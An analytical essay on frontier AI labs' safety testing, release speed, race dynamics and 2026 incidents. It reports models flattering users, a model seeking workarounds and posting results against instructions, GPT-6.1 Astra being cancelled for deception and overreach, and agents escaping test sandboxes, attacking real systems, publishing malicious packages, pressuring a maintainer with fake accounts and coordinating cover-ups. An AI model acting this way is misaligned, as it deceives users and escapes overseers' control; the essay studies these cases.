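The lab then compares the results with its safety framework, the policy that sets out which risks it tests for and what it will do if a model crosses a threshold. The results are often ambiguous, and somebody has to decide whether they justify delaying the launch. At OpenAI, an internal safety group may review that decision, and a board committee oversees it.

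The lab can also change the framework. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, report that in April 2025 OpenAI stopped testing models before release for their power to persuade or manipulate people, and planned to rely on its terms of service and monitoring instead. A safety researcher from another organisation thought this reasonable, since persuasion is hard to test in advance. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, objected that OpenAI had also dropped a requirement to test fine-tuned models.

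Labs usually publish a system card, a report on the tests and their results, along with the model. They can easily postpone the card because the product works without it. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that same month without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model. Goldman and Kahn write that other companies had published their reports months late or not at all.

The last step is staged access, in which selected customers get the model before everyone else. It helps only if each stage lasts long enough for faults to appear and for the lab to fix them.

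### Days instead of six months

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had drastically cut its testing time. Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) says eight people told the newspaper that staff and outside groups had just days to evaluate recent models. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* says that, according to the newspaper, GPT-4, released in 2023, was tested for six months, while o3, which was about to come out, was tested for days. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the Financial Times that some of its dangerous abilities were found only two months into the tests. Testers with a few days would have missed those, unless their methods had improved.

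They probably did have better methods, which makes the comparison a little unfair. OpenAI also spent GPT-4's six months making the model safer as well as testing it. Johannes Heidecke, who led safety systems at OpenAI, replied that automated tests had made the work more efficient and that the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. But efficiency doesn't address the newspaper's other findings, including that OpenAI had run its fine-tuning tests for dangerous misuse only on older, weaker models. The safety report for o3-mini, for instance, gave a fine-tuned GPT-4o's result on a biological task but no such result for any newer model.

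Testers had also worked on checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved before its training is complete. A former technical employee called this bad practice, while OpenAI said the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. Outsiders can't start testing early without using some checkpoints. But later training can change the model's behaviour, so the lab needs to repeat at least the most important tests on the version it releases.

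An update to GPT-4o that same month showed how much further training can change a model. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that flattered users and endorsed their doubts and angry impulses. The company began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025) that its automated tests had looked good and a small group of users had liked the new version, but some expert testers had felt that its behaviour was slightly off. The company had no test for sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear, and released the update anyway, which it later called the wrong decision. One likely cause of the sycophancy was that the training had started to reward answers that users marked with a thumbs-up.

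This is strong evidence that a lab released a model it should have held back, since the lab admits it, but weak evidence that the testers needed more time, because they noticed the problem in the time they had. The lab trusted its automated test results over their judgement, and another month of the same tests would only have produced more good results.

### The lawsuits over ChatGPT

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court in August 2025, after their 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, they allege that the company launched GPT-4o early, in May 2024, to come out a day before a Google event, and that it compressed months of planned safety testing into one week. OpenAI denies that it caused Adam's death.

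The allegation about testing has some independent support. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had squeezed its tests of GPT-4o for catastrophic risks into one week. The company said the launch had been stressful but that it had not cut corners. But those tests covered dangers such as weapons and would have revealed little about how the chatbot treated a suicidal teenager over several months. Even if the Raines prove that the testing was rushed, they may struggle to prove that more of it would have protected their son.

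Similar suits followed, and 33 coordinated cases were before Judge Ethan Schulman in the same court in December 2026, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The families say that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to encourage emotional intimacy at the expense of safety, and they consider this a product defect. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, which would exempt it from the stricter standards of product liability law. According to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, the families do not yet know whether the law can hold the company responsible. The claim that OpenAI rushed its tests remains an allegation.

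### What only real use can show

The labs' main reply is that some faults never show up in tests. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives the example of a model that could work alone for very long periods and that disproved the unit distance conjecture. Earlier models stopped and returned to the user when a restriction blocked them, but this one often kept looking for a workaround, which OpenAI's existing tests had not revealed.

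OpenAI staff discovered the model's misbehaviour during limited, monitored use inside the company. They paused access and turned the failures into new tests. They also trained the model to retain its instructions for longer, and built a monitor that tracks a whole session instead of checking each action separately. When they replayed some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. The company restored limited access and, several weeks later, had seen no serious attempt to get round the safeguards.

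I find this convincing as a case against relying on a fixed set of tests, one might add, 

but less so as a case for early release.

 

The discovery came before the public could use the model, so it supports a longer period of monitored internal use at least as well, which is close to what the critics want.

If a fault appeared in one conversation in 100,000, and each of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users in spring 2025 had one conversation in a week, the fault would appear in about 5,000 conversations that week.

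| Who meets the model | Conversations | Expected cases of the fault | Chance of at least one case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human testers | 10,000 | 0.1 | 10% |
| Automated tests | 300,000 | 3 | 95% |
| 1% of users for a week | 5 million | 50 | Nearly 100% |
| All users for a week | 500 million | 5,000 | Nearly 100% |

Heidecke's point about automation holds here, because automated tests will probably trigger a fault that human testers would miss. But software also has to recognise the fault, and somebody must have thought to look for it. OpenAI's tests missed GPT-4o's sycophancy for that reason. Automation also saves less time as tasks get longer. Testing an agent on a week-long task takes a week, however many copies the lab runs at once.

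The best argument for iterative deployment is that releasing a model to 1% of users first would reveal a fault while doing a hundredth of the harm of a full release. This works only if the lab's measurements can detect the fault. The users who tried the flattering version of GPT-4o liked it, so their reactions made the release look safer than it was.

The argument also assumes that the lab can undo the damage. OpenAI could withdraw a flattering model within days, but it couldn't reverse decisions people had made on its advice, and no update can reverse a death. OpenAI also couldn't take back a research result that the long-running model posted on a public website during internal use, against its instructions. The company quickly closed the submission, but other people had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries in the same contest cite it. That result was harmless, but a leaked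 password or medical record would have been just as hard to retrieve.

Open-weight models are the clearest case for testing before release, because anyone can download and modify them and the lab can't recall the copies. Before releasing its gpt-oss models, OpenAI fine-tuned them for dangerous uses to estimate the worst that somebody else could do with them. Outside reviewers spent several weeks on its methods, and OpenAI changed the final procedure in response to their comments. Any model that could help with a biological attack also needs testing before release, since the first serious misuse might be catastrophic. The critics are right about the timing of tests for harms like these.

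### Releases that labs limited or cancelled in 2026

Anthropic at first gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations because of the model's hacking ability. About nine weeks later it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026) says that safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model.

Staged release suits this kind of danger because defenders can use the time to fix flaws. But the head start lasts only until another company sells a comparable model, and organisations outside the programme have to wait for others to repair the software they use. Staged access for one risk is also not a general test, since security teams are poorly placed to find out how a model treats a lonely teenager.

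OpenAI "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling" (*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*) in August, after a break-in during internal tests and early signs that its next model, Astra, might reach the highest level of hacking ability in its safety framework. It stopped one kind of training for two weeks, and Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that its largest planned runs stayed on hold after that. The new safeguards increased the computing needed for parts of the training by an average of 20%. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests this may have been the first time a frontier lab publicly slowed a model because of its hacking ability. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September.

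On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had intended to launch in October. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and went beyond what users had asked without checking back. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, adds that OpenAI had expected the model to work much better without human help. Customers would presumably have paid for that ability, but it also makes such faults more dangerous.

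The cancellation is the best evidence against the claim that labs release whatever they have ready. In April 2025 OpenAI overruled testers who disliked the GPT-4o update. Seventeen months later it cancelled a much more important launch because of the results of alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. But it already had GPT-6 Astra on the market, so it had less to lose by waiting than a company with nothing new to sell. OpenAI also set the standard and ran the tests itself.

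OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* that its stricter requirements are slowing releases. They may well be, but releases are still fast by the standards of 2023. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, about two months after GPT-6 Astra, whereas GPT-4 spent six months in testing alone.

### Outside checks since 2025

Some outsiders now see more of the labs' work. In 2025 several organisations read the written reasoning of OpenAI's models during tests. After the break-in of July 2026, METR and Redwood Research published their own investigations, and in October METR examined AI research inside Anthropic. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI uses outside testers for its most capable models. But these accounts describe what testers could see and leave out how many days they had, so we can't tell from them whether testing time has gone back up since the Financial Times report.

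The law has changed too. The Decoder noted in April 2025 that there were no mandatory global rules for safety testing. By May 2026, OpenAI (2026) had published a framework to show how its practices fit a California law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models.

In the United States, an executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) argues that the result is a licensing system in practice, although the order says it isn't. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*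 (Stan, 2026) reports that the administration also asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, with customers approved one by one.

Thirty days would be a clear improvement on the few days that testers described in 2025, but it is the maximum, and the quality of the tests matters as much as their length. The public can't judge that quality. The government was still refusing to release information about the framework in early November, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (November 2026).

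A testing deadline based on the public release date may also come too late for some risks. In Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), one company said it had completed its outside safety tests only after its own staff had used the model widely. Another had finished the tests for scheming and hacking before such use, but not all of the other tests. At OpenAI, a model in internal use can access the internet, the company's messages and its source code, so it can do damage before any customer sees it.

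OpenAI now says checks should start even earlier. On the day it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which proposes requiring labs to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. Ideally, the documents would form a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and is still working on the rules.

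## Does competition for profit weaken safety?

A lab that holds a model back for another month of tests gives its rivals a month to catch up. Many critics think this pressure makes labs less cautious, whether they want profit or fear what a rival would build. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model of this idea.

### How a race wears down caution

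In the model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its hostility to the rival, so at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

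Take two firms with e = 1 and μ = 1, neither of which knows how capable it or the other is. If both are completely careful, each has an even chance of winning and an expected value of 0.5. If one cuts its safety to 0.9, its chance of winning rises to 59.5% and its expected value to 0.595 × 0.9 = 0.54. The other firm has the same incentive, and both keep cutting until neither gains by going further. With n teams, that happens at

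s = μ/(en)

or at complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. For the two firms it gives 0.5. A further cut to 0.4 would lower a firm's expected value slightly, from 0.25 to 0.24, so they stop there. The chance of disaster is now 50%, and each firm can expect half of what it would have had if both had stayed careful.

The table gives the chance of disaster for other cases, all with μ = 1.

| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
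|---|---|---|---|
| Two firms, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two firms, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five firms, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Five firms, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Hostility between teams always raises the risk, and extra rivals usually do too. To the surprise of Armstrong and colleagues, so does knowledge of the teams' capabilities. A team that knows it is weak skimps on safety to catch up. When every team's capability is known to all, the leader only has to stay ahead of the runner-up, and its safety level is its lead divided by e, the level of hostility. A leader that is only slightly ahead therefore takes almost no precautions. The risk falls as μ rises, because skill then matters more and skimping matters less. At μ = 2, two teams that don't know their own or each other's capabilities would take every precaution even at full hostility.

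Profit has no special role in this model. A charity convinced that its rivals would ruin the world would have an e close to 1 and would cut corners on safety, just as a company chasing a monopoly would.

The model also leaves out liability. If the firm that caused a disaster also had to bear a loss half as large as the prize for success, the safety level in the example would be 0.83. If the loss were as large as the prize, both firms would be completely careful. Courts can impose losses on that scale for a chatbot's bad advice, but they probably couldn't after a catastrophe, because no firm can pay more than it owns.

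The model also leaves out customers. It treats every precaution as a delay, but a bank may pay more for an agent that won't delete its records, so some safety work pays for itself. This incentive helps with faults that buyers notice, but much less with the risk that somebody uses an AI system to attack people who never bought it. The teams in the model also race only once, whereas real labs release AI systems every few months and can respond to a rival's restraint with their own.

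### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic set out to show that a company could resist this pressure. In September 2023 it published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which required it to have stricter safeguards in place if a model reached a certain level of dangerous ability. The company said at the time that the policy would require it to pause training more powerful models if its safety work fell behind. Version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment.

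| | Earlier versions | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards fall behind | Pause training of more powerful models | Delay development if Anthropic's leaders think that it leads the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant |
| Safeguards for the most dangerous models | Anthropic's own duty, though largely undefined | Separate lists: what Anthropic will do alone, and what it recommends to the whole industry |
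| Safety plans | Requirements for training and launching models | Public goals, on which Anthropic grades itself |
| Account of the risks | Centred on whether a model has crossed a threshold | A Risk Report every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances |

Time magazine reported the new condition for a delay and quoted Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, as saying that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". In its own announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. First, the thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. In biology, its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could not confidently call them safe, but the results didn't prove them dangerous. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and more powerful models are available by the time such trials finish. Second, governments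 had moved slowly. Third, the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. The research organisation RAND considers security against the most capable states "currently not possible".

The ambiguity is real, but it is a weak reason to loosen a safety policy, and Anthropic says it responded to earlier doubts by adding safeguards. The point about impossible safeguards is stronger, since a promise that can't be kept doesn't protect anyone. But the pause was meant for exactly that case, and a company that couldn't build the safeguards was supposed to stop until it could.

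Critics therefore called the change a broken promise. They argued that a commitment to stop matters only when stopping would hurt the company, and that Anthropic gained two and a half years of goodwill from its commitment, then withdrew it before the hardest test arrived. Anthropic replies that the policy was always "a living document". Earlier versions did have exceptions, which grew over time. In 2023 Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing recklessly towards catastrophe. From October 2024 it could also lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent protection. By 2026 competitors' behaviour had become a reason to give up the general commitment. Armstrong and colleagues describe this kind of ratchet, in which each team lowers its precautions slightly in response to the others.

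Kaplan's explanation is about the best evidence there is that competition weakens safety, because a senior officer of the company named competition as the reason. It is weaker evidence that the profit motive does, since a lab that feared its rivals but didn't care about money could have made the same change.

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute, gave a more mixed verdict. One advantage of the new policy is that outsiders now get a regular account of the risks, which they can dispute and have disputed. In May, METR (2026) found that the first Risk Report did not adequately support its conclusion about AI that automates AI research. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey that METR thought was too small and too loosely worded to prove much. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that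 Anthropic's models of mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Such public disagreement is useful, but it doesn't stop a training run, as the old commitment could have done.

### Faster progress and a call to slow down

METR's other study that month assessed the pace of AI research at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks there, from 12 August to 29 October, holding about fifteen interviews and reviewing internal data. METR took no payment. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't be surprised if the figure were as low as 1.3 times or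 as high as 3 times.

METR could publish only part of its evidence, a combined benchmark score that had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval: 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain it. The published figures alone would justify a less confident conclusion. METR relied more on evidence that Anthropic redacted, so the public has to trust METR's judgement.

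On 12 September, in the middle of those eleven weeks, Anthropic's chief executive called for a slowdown. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons. AI had begun to speed up its own development, which could outrun anyone's ability to control it. And in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive joined the call.

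Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each company gives outside evaluators the access an employee would have. Second, companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of AI development. Third, governments negotiate with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately and unilaterally committed to the first step.

Anthropic can easily be accused of inconsistency. In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani (2026) set METR's finding beside Amodei's essay and the company's plans for what could be the largest stock-market listing ever. Jacob Coxon had left Anthropic days before the essay, accusing both it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026).

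However, METR's finding is not good evidence of hypocrisy. Nearly all the progress it measured came before the essay, and Amodei gave the acceleration as his first reason for writing it. Anthropic's next actions are more awkward for the company. The one step it took alone lets outsiders verify a slowdown but doesn't itself slow anything, and about eight weeks later it released Claude Fable 5.2. The release didn't contradict the essay, because Amodei had said that pacing didn't mean halting training or technical progress. But readers would have been wrong to take "We must slow the pace" to mean that Anthropic would slow down whatever its rivals did.

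In Anthropic's first reply, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called a pause "infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might then get ahead. He proposed laws that would bind every frontier company, including a speed limit on AI that improves itself. A few days later, an Anthropic executive wrote to a British House of Commons committee that had asked about the redactions. In the letter, *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) broadly accepted METR's conclusions and said the company had begun to take voluntary steps towards the proposed laws.

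In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei asserts without argument that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. The objection matters because the case against pausing depends on that claim. Amodei himself says Anthropic would stop if it came to think nobody could build AI safely.

### Resignations, dismissals and the ownership of OpenAI

The most damaging testimony about OpenAI has come from its own safety staff. Jan Leike, who co-led its team on controlling AI smarter than people, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He also said his team had struggled to get computing power, though OpenAI had promised it a fifth of what the company had secured by mid-2023. Altman replied that Leike was right and the company had a lot more to do. Leike joined Anthropic the same month, so his later views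 are those of a competitor. But he made these complaints as he was leaving OpenAI, and the company could have rebutted the one about computing power with figures.

OpenAI's ownership has also changed since it began as a non-profit in 2015. In 2019 it created a for-profit arm whose first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, with anything above that going to the non-profit. At the end of 2024 it proposed to end the non-profit's control, but it dropped that part of the plan the following May. In October 2025 it finished converting the for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose along with shareholders' returns, and removed the cap on profits. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept about 26% of the shares and the right to appoint the board, while Microsoft had about 27%.

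Critics see OpenAI's conversion as a victory for investors' interests, but its terms are less one-sided. Under conditions agreed with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns, when deciding questions of safety or security. The old cap on investors' returns, at 100 times their investment, also didn't restrain the company while it was losing money. Removing the cap matters more for the future, because investors who can earn without limit have more to lose from every delay. Whether the safety condition holds will depend on the directors, whose deliberations the public can't observe.

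On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reports both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026). OpenAI says an investigation found that the three had broken its rules on sensitive information, which it called a "breach of trust". It says the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak says that talking to METR was his job, and that he was told the problem was how he had communicated with it. The three also fear that the company's messages about the dismissals have discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly.

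Both accounts could be partly true. A researcher can break a confidentiality rule while doing useful safety work, and a company can enforce a reasonable rule more harshly against people who annoy it. To judge how far each account is true, someone independent would have to read the messages to METR and find out how OpenAI treated similar breaches by staff who weren't working on safety. Whichever account is right, the researcher's colleagues now have a reason to say less to outside evaluators, who learn a great deal from lab employees.

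### When an accurate claim still serves the industry

Green objects to hype because it gives the industry power. Green and two co-authors define hype as speculative stories that present AI as transformative, inevitable and urgently necessary. If such stories entrench the industry even when they are accurate, teaching people more about AI won't help much. Green and the co-authors instead recommend contesting the industry by discrediting those who spread hype and organising people to demand other uses of the technology, or none.

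Anthropic's claims about its own speed are a good test case. Tom's Hardware reports that, days after filing to go public, the company announced that a typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that the eightfold figure "is almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, so the company wasn't simply exaggerating. METR later confirmed that the company was accelerating. Green's argument applies even to largely accurate claims, because a story about machines that build themselves makes a company look important and impossible to stop, and investors were about to decide what Anthropic was worth.

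The argument is most useful against claims of inevitability. "Our rivals will build it anyway" is an industry forecast that companies help make true by acting on it. If legislators also believe this forecast, they may give up on rules that could have worked.

But the definition is too broad to identify anything a company should stop doing. It covers a lab that misleads the public by playing down its progress, but also one that entrenches itself by reporting that progress accurately. Warnings can also reduce the power of the company that issues them. If Amodei's essays led to a speed limit with outside inspectors, the public would have more say over AI and Anthropic would have somewhat less. The details of such a law would show whether Green is right about this case. Limits that existing companies could meet easily but newcomers couldn't would strengthen Anthropic's position, and Amodei acknowledges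 that people accuse the company of seeking that.

### What one careful firm can achieve

Anthropic mainly defends its existence by arguing that other companies will copy a cautious company only if it is near the frontier. Amodei calls this a "Race to the Top". For example, he asks recruits who accept a job to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices decided it. He writes that after a few such conversations, those companies become much more interested in that practice. Anthropic also points out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety frameworks within months of its own in 2023.

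If rivals copied the policy when Anthropic tightened it, they may also copy the version without a pause. Amodei concedes that a leading company speeds up the whole field. In the race model, with full hostility and nobody aware of their capabilities, a third firm raises the chance of disaster from 50% to 67%. It would have to reduce hostility among all the firms by a third to offset that increase. But the model treats all firms as alike, so it can't represent one that values safety for its own sake.

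Anthropic's other defence is that restraint by one company only hands the lead to a less careful one. According to Tom's Hardware, the company said it would slow down or pause only if rivals near the frontier verifiably did the same. The race model supports this defence less than one might expect. Suppose one of the two hostile firms commits to complete safety, and the other knows it. The other firm no longer has to keep up with a rival that skimps on safety, and its best choice is a safety level of about 0.82. That firm wins two races in three, but the chance of disaster falls from 50% to 12%. The careful firm also gains, with its expected value rising from 0.25 to 0.33. Even if the other firm ignored the commitment and kept its safety level at 0.5, the risk would fall to 44%, though the careful firm would then lose half its expected value.

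The benefit depends on the promise being binding. Once the rival has relaxed, the careful firm would gain by cutting its own precautions, and a rival that foresees this won't relax. Public goals that a company grades itself on can't provide the same benefit, which is a serious argument against the February 2026 change.

Anthropic's defence is stronger when there are more firms. If one of five hostile firms drops out, the risk falls only from 80% to 75%. Anthropic has at least two close American competitors, and Chinese developers are some months behind. Stopping alone would therefore probably achieve little, but a binding promise about how carefully Anthropic will proceed could still be worth making.

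Labs sometimes put caution ahead of profit, as OpenAI did by shelving GPT-6.1 Astra and Anthropic did by holding back Mythos Preview. Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for its mission. These decisions show that profit doesn't always override safety, but they don't show how often it does, because a lab is much more likely to announce a model it withheld than a test it skipped.

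### Evidence that separates a motive from an excuse

A company that races for profit and one that races out of fear of its rivals will usually behave the same way and give the same explanation. In a typical case, Anthropic told METR that the information it had redacted could help other developers, and White's letter to the Commons committee added that it is "highly commercially sensitive". Both are surely true, and either would have been enough reason to redact it. The race model doesn't settle whether secrecy is good for safety. In the model, risk is lowest when no firm knows even its own strength, but once firms know it, sharing that knowledge can reduce the risk if hostility between them is moderate.

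The two motives can be told apart once a lab takes the lead, since a lab that was racing only because others were ahead should then slow down. Version 3.0 has a condition of that kind, but Anthropic's own leaders decide whether it has been met. In November, Epoch AI rated the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI as roughly equal, so neither company has to regard itself as the leader. The race model also implies that both companies will be least careful when they are tied.

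A company's statements about inconvenient facts that are hard to check are also useful evidence. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August Risk Report. In the public version, Anthropic said AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, which METR read, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and added that it was plausible the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. Anthropic did think its estimate was more likely too high than too low, so the public sentence was defensible, though it was also the more comfortable one to publish. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), thinks Anthropic has already crossed the "dramatic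 acceleration" threshold in its own policy.

A lab would find it harder to present its division of computing power favourably. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log every job their chips run and publish the totals. In their example, research on making models more capable takes 66% of a lab's computing power in an ordinary year. During a slowdown it takes 20%, while serving customers takes 51%. They think a basic version of the scheme would be too easy to cheat, but that stricter audits could keep the error to about 6%, far too little to hide a change of that size. The lab would also keep its paying customers during such a slowdown. A company that refused to slow down while its rivals were verifiably doing so could no longer say that it was racing only because they were.

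Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that labs report how they allocate their computing power, and gives a snapshot of Anthropic's own figures. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, but according to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic dropped that check midway through the assessment, before METR had reached any conclusion.

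## Can AI be both overhyped and dangerous?

Amodei, whose company sells AI agents, warned that a swarm of them might take over the internet. Bender, Hanna and Gebru think that such warnings advertise the product and draw attention away from the harm it already does. Safety researchers reply that many people who give these warnings have nothing to sell, and that the warnings are based on tests. Both sides cite the same series of security tests, in which AI models got into real computer systems, as evidence for their view.

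### Are the warnings advertisements?

The marketing argument starts from the point that a company that says its product could end the world is also saying that the product is extraordinarily powerful, which investors hope to hear. The argument also covers people outside the companies. Bender and Hanna's book, as Eye magazine summarises it, argues that "doomers" merely add to the hype, because they exaggerate the industry's importance and ignore its present threats to people and the planet. Duran, introducing the interview with Gebru, asks whether the apocalyptic story is a marketing scheme for seizing natural resources and consolidating power. NeoTeo's *Timnit Gebru says AI doom talk can obscure today’s harms* (2026) reports her further argument that talk of extinction can distract people from human accountability.

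The argument assumes that warnings make AI look powerful and that the companies gain from this. Both assumptions are often true, and Green's account of hype requires only these two. Dismissing the warnings requires assuming also that people give them because of this gain, and that a warning given for that reason is probably false. But a warning can be true even if the person giving it profits from it, as when a company that sells burglar alarms warns about burglars.

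If frightening stories helped sales, companies should be eager to tell them, but their record is mixed. Futrelle (2026), in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, writes that OpenAI acknowledged its agents' attack on a German wiki after Reuters had reported it. Outside researchers uncovered another attack, on the code repository RubyGems, and OpenAI called its agents' actions there "benign". Gebru and Bender themselves write that Meta disclosed its incident reluctantly, although they think Anthropic was proud of its own.

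The safety researchers' reply has weak points too, because they may still have financial motives and could be wrong even if they are sincere. Coxon gave up a job at Anthropic, and Futrelle reports that two more researchers, one at Anthropic and one at Google DeepMind, announced in the same month that they were leaving for METR. Leaving removes the most obvious commercial motive, but former employees can keep shares, safety organisations need donors who worry about AI, and Hubinger still works for Anthropic.

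Tests are better evidence than career moves, but they support narrower claims than those in many of the warnings. Hubinger's estimate of a 10% chance that AI kills everyone within a decade did not come from a test. Cotra, who helped to investigate the largest of the break-ins, wrote that it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", but nobody has a way to measure that distance. Predicting the end of humanity from a model's attacks on strangers during a hacking exercise requires further assumptions about how capable models will become and whether people could still stop them.

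### What happened during the tests

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test system through a previously unknown flaw. The models then entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR and Redwood Research later investigated. According to Futrelle, they found that about 1,200 agents had used message boards they had built to coordinate the attack and the attempts to cover it up.

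The disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the three incidents it found, and in September the company added a fourth, from January. All four happened in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The instructions said there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open.

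Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software library, and 15 outside machines installed it. One of those machines leaked credentials, which the model used to enter a security company's database. An internal research model broke into another organisation's systems but stopped when it concluded the systems were real.

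The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had deliberately connected its test to the internet and switched off some safety filters, according to its *Incident Report*. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer into accepting it. The attempts failed, and AISI knows of no resulting harm. AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions across 122 attempts at two exercises (quoted in Willison, 2026). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs. Meta and Google have also reported break-ins by their models.

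### Careless companies or misaligned models

Gebru and Bender argue in their September column that words such as "rogue" help companies by marketing their software as superhuman and by moving responsibility onto it, so the people who built it can avoid answering for what they did. bianet published their argument in Turkish in *Bu yazın yapay zekâ abartısına aldanmayın* (2026).

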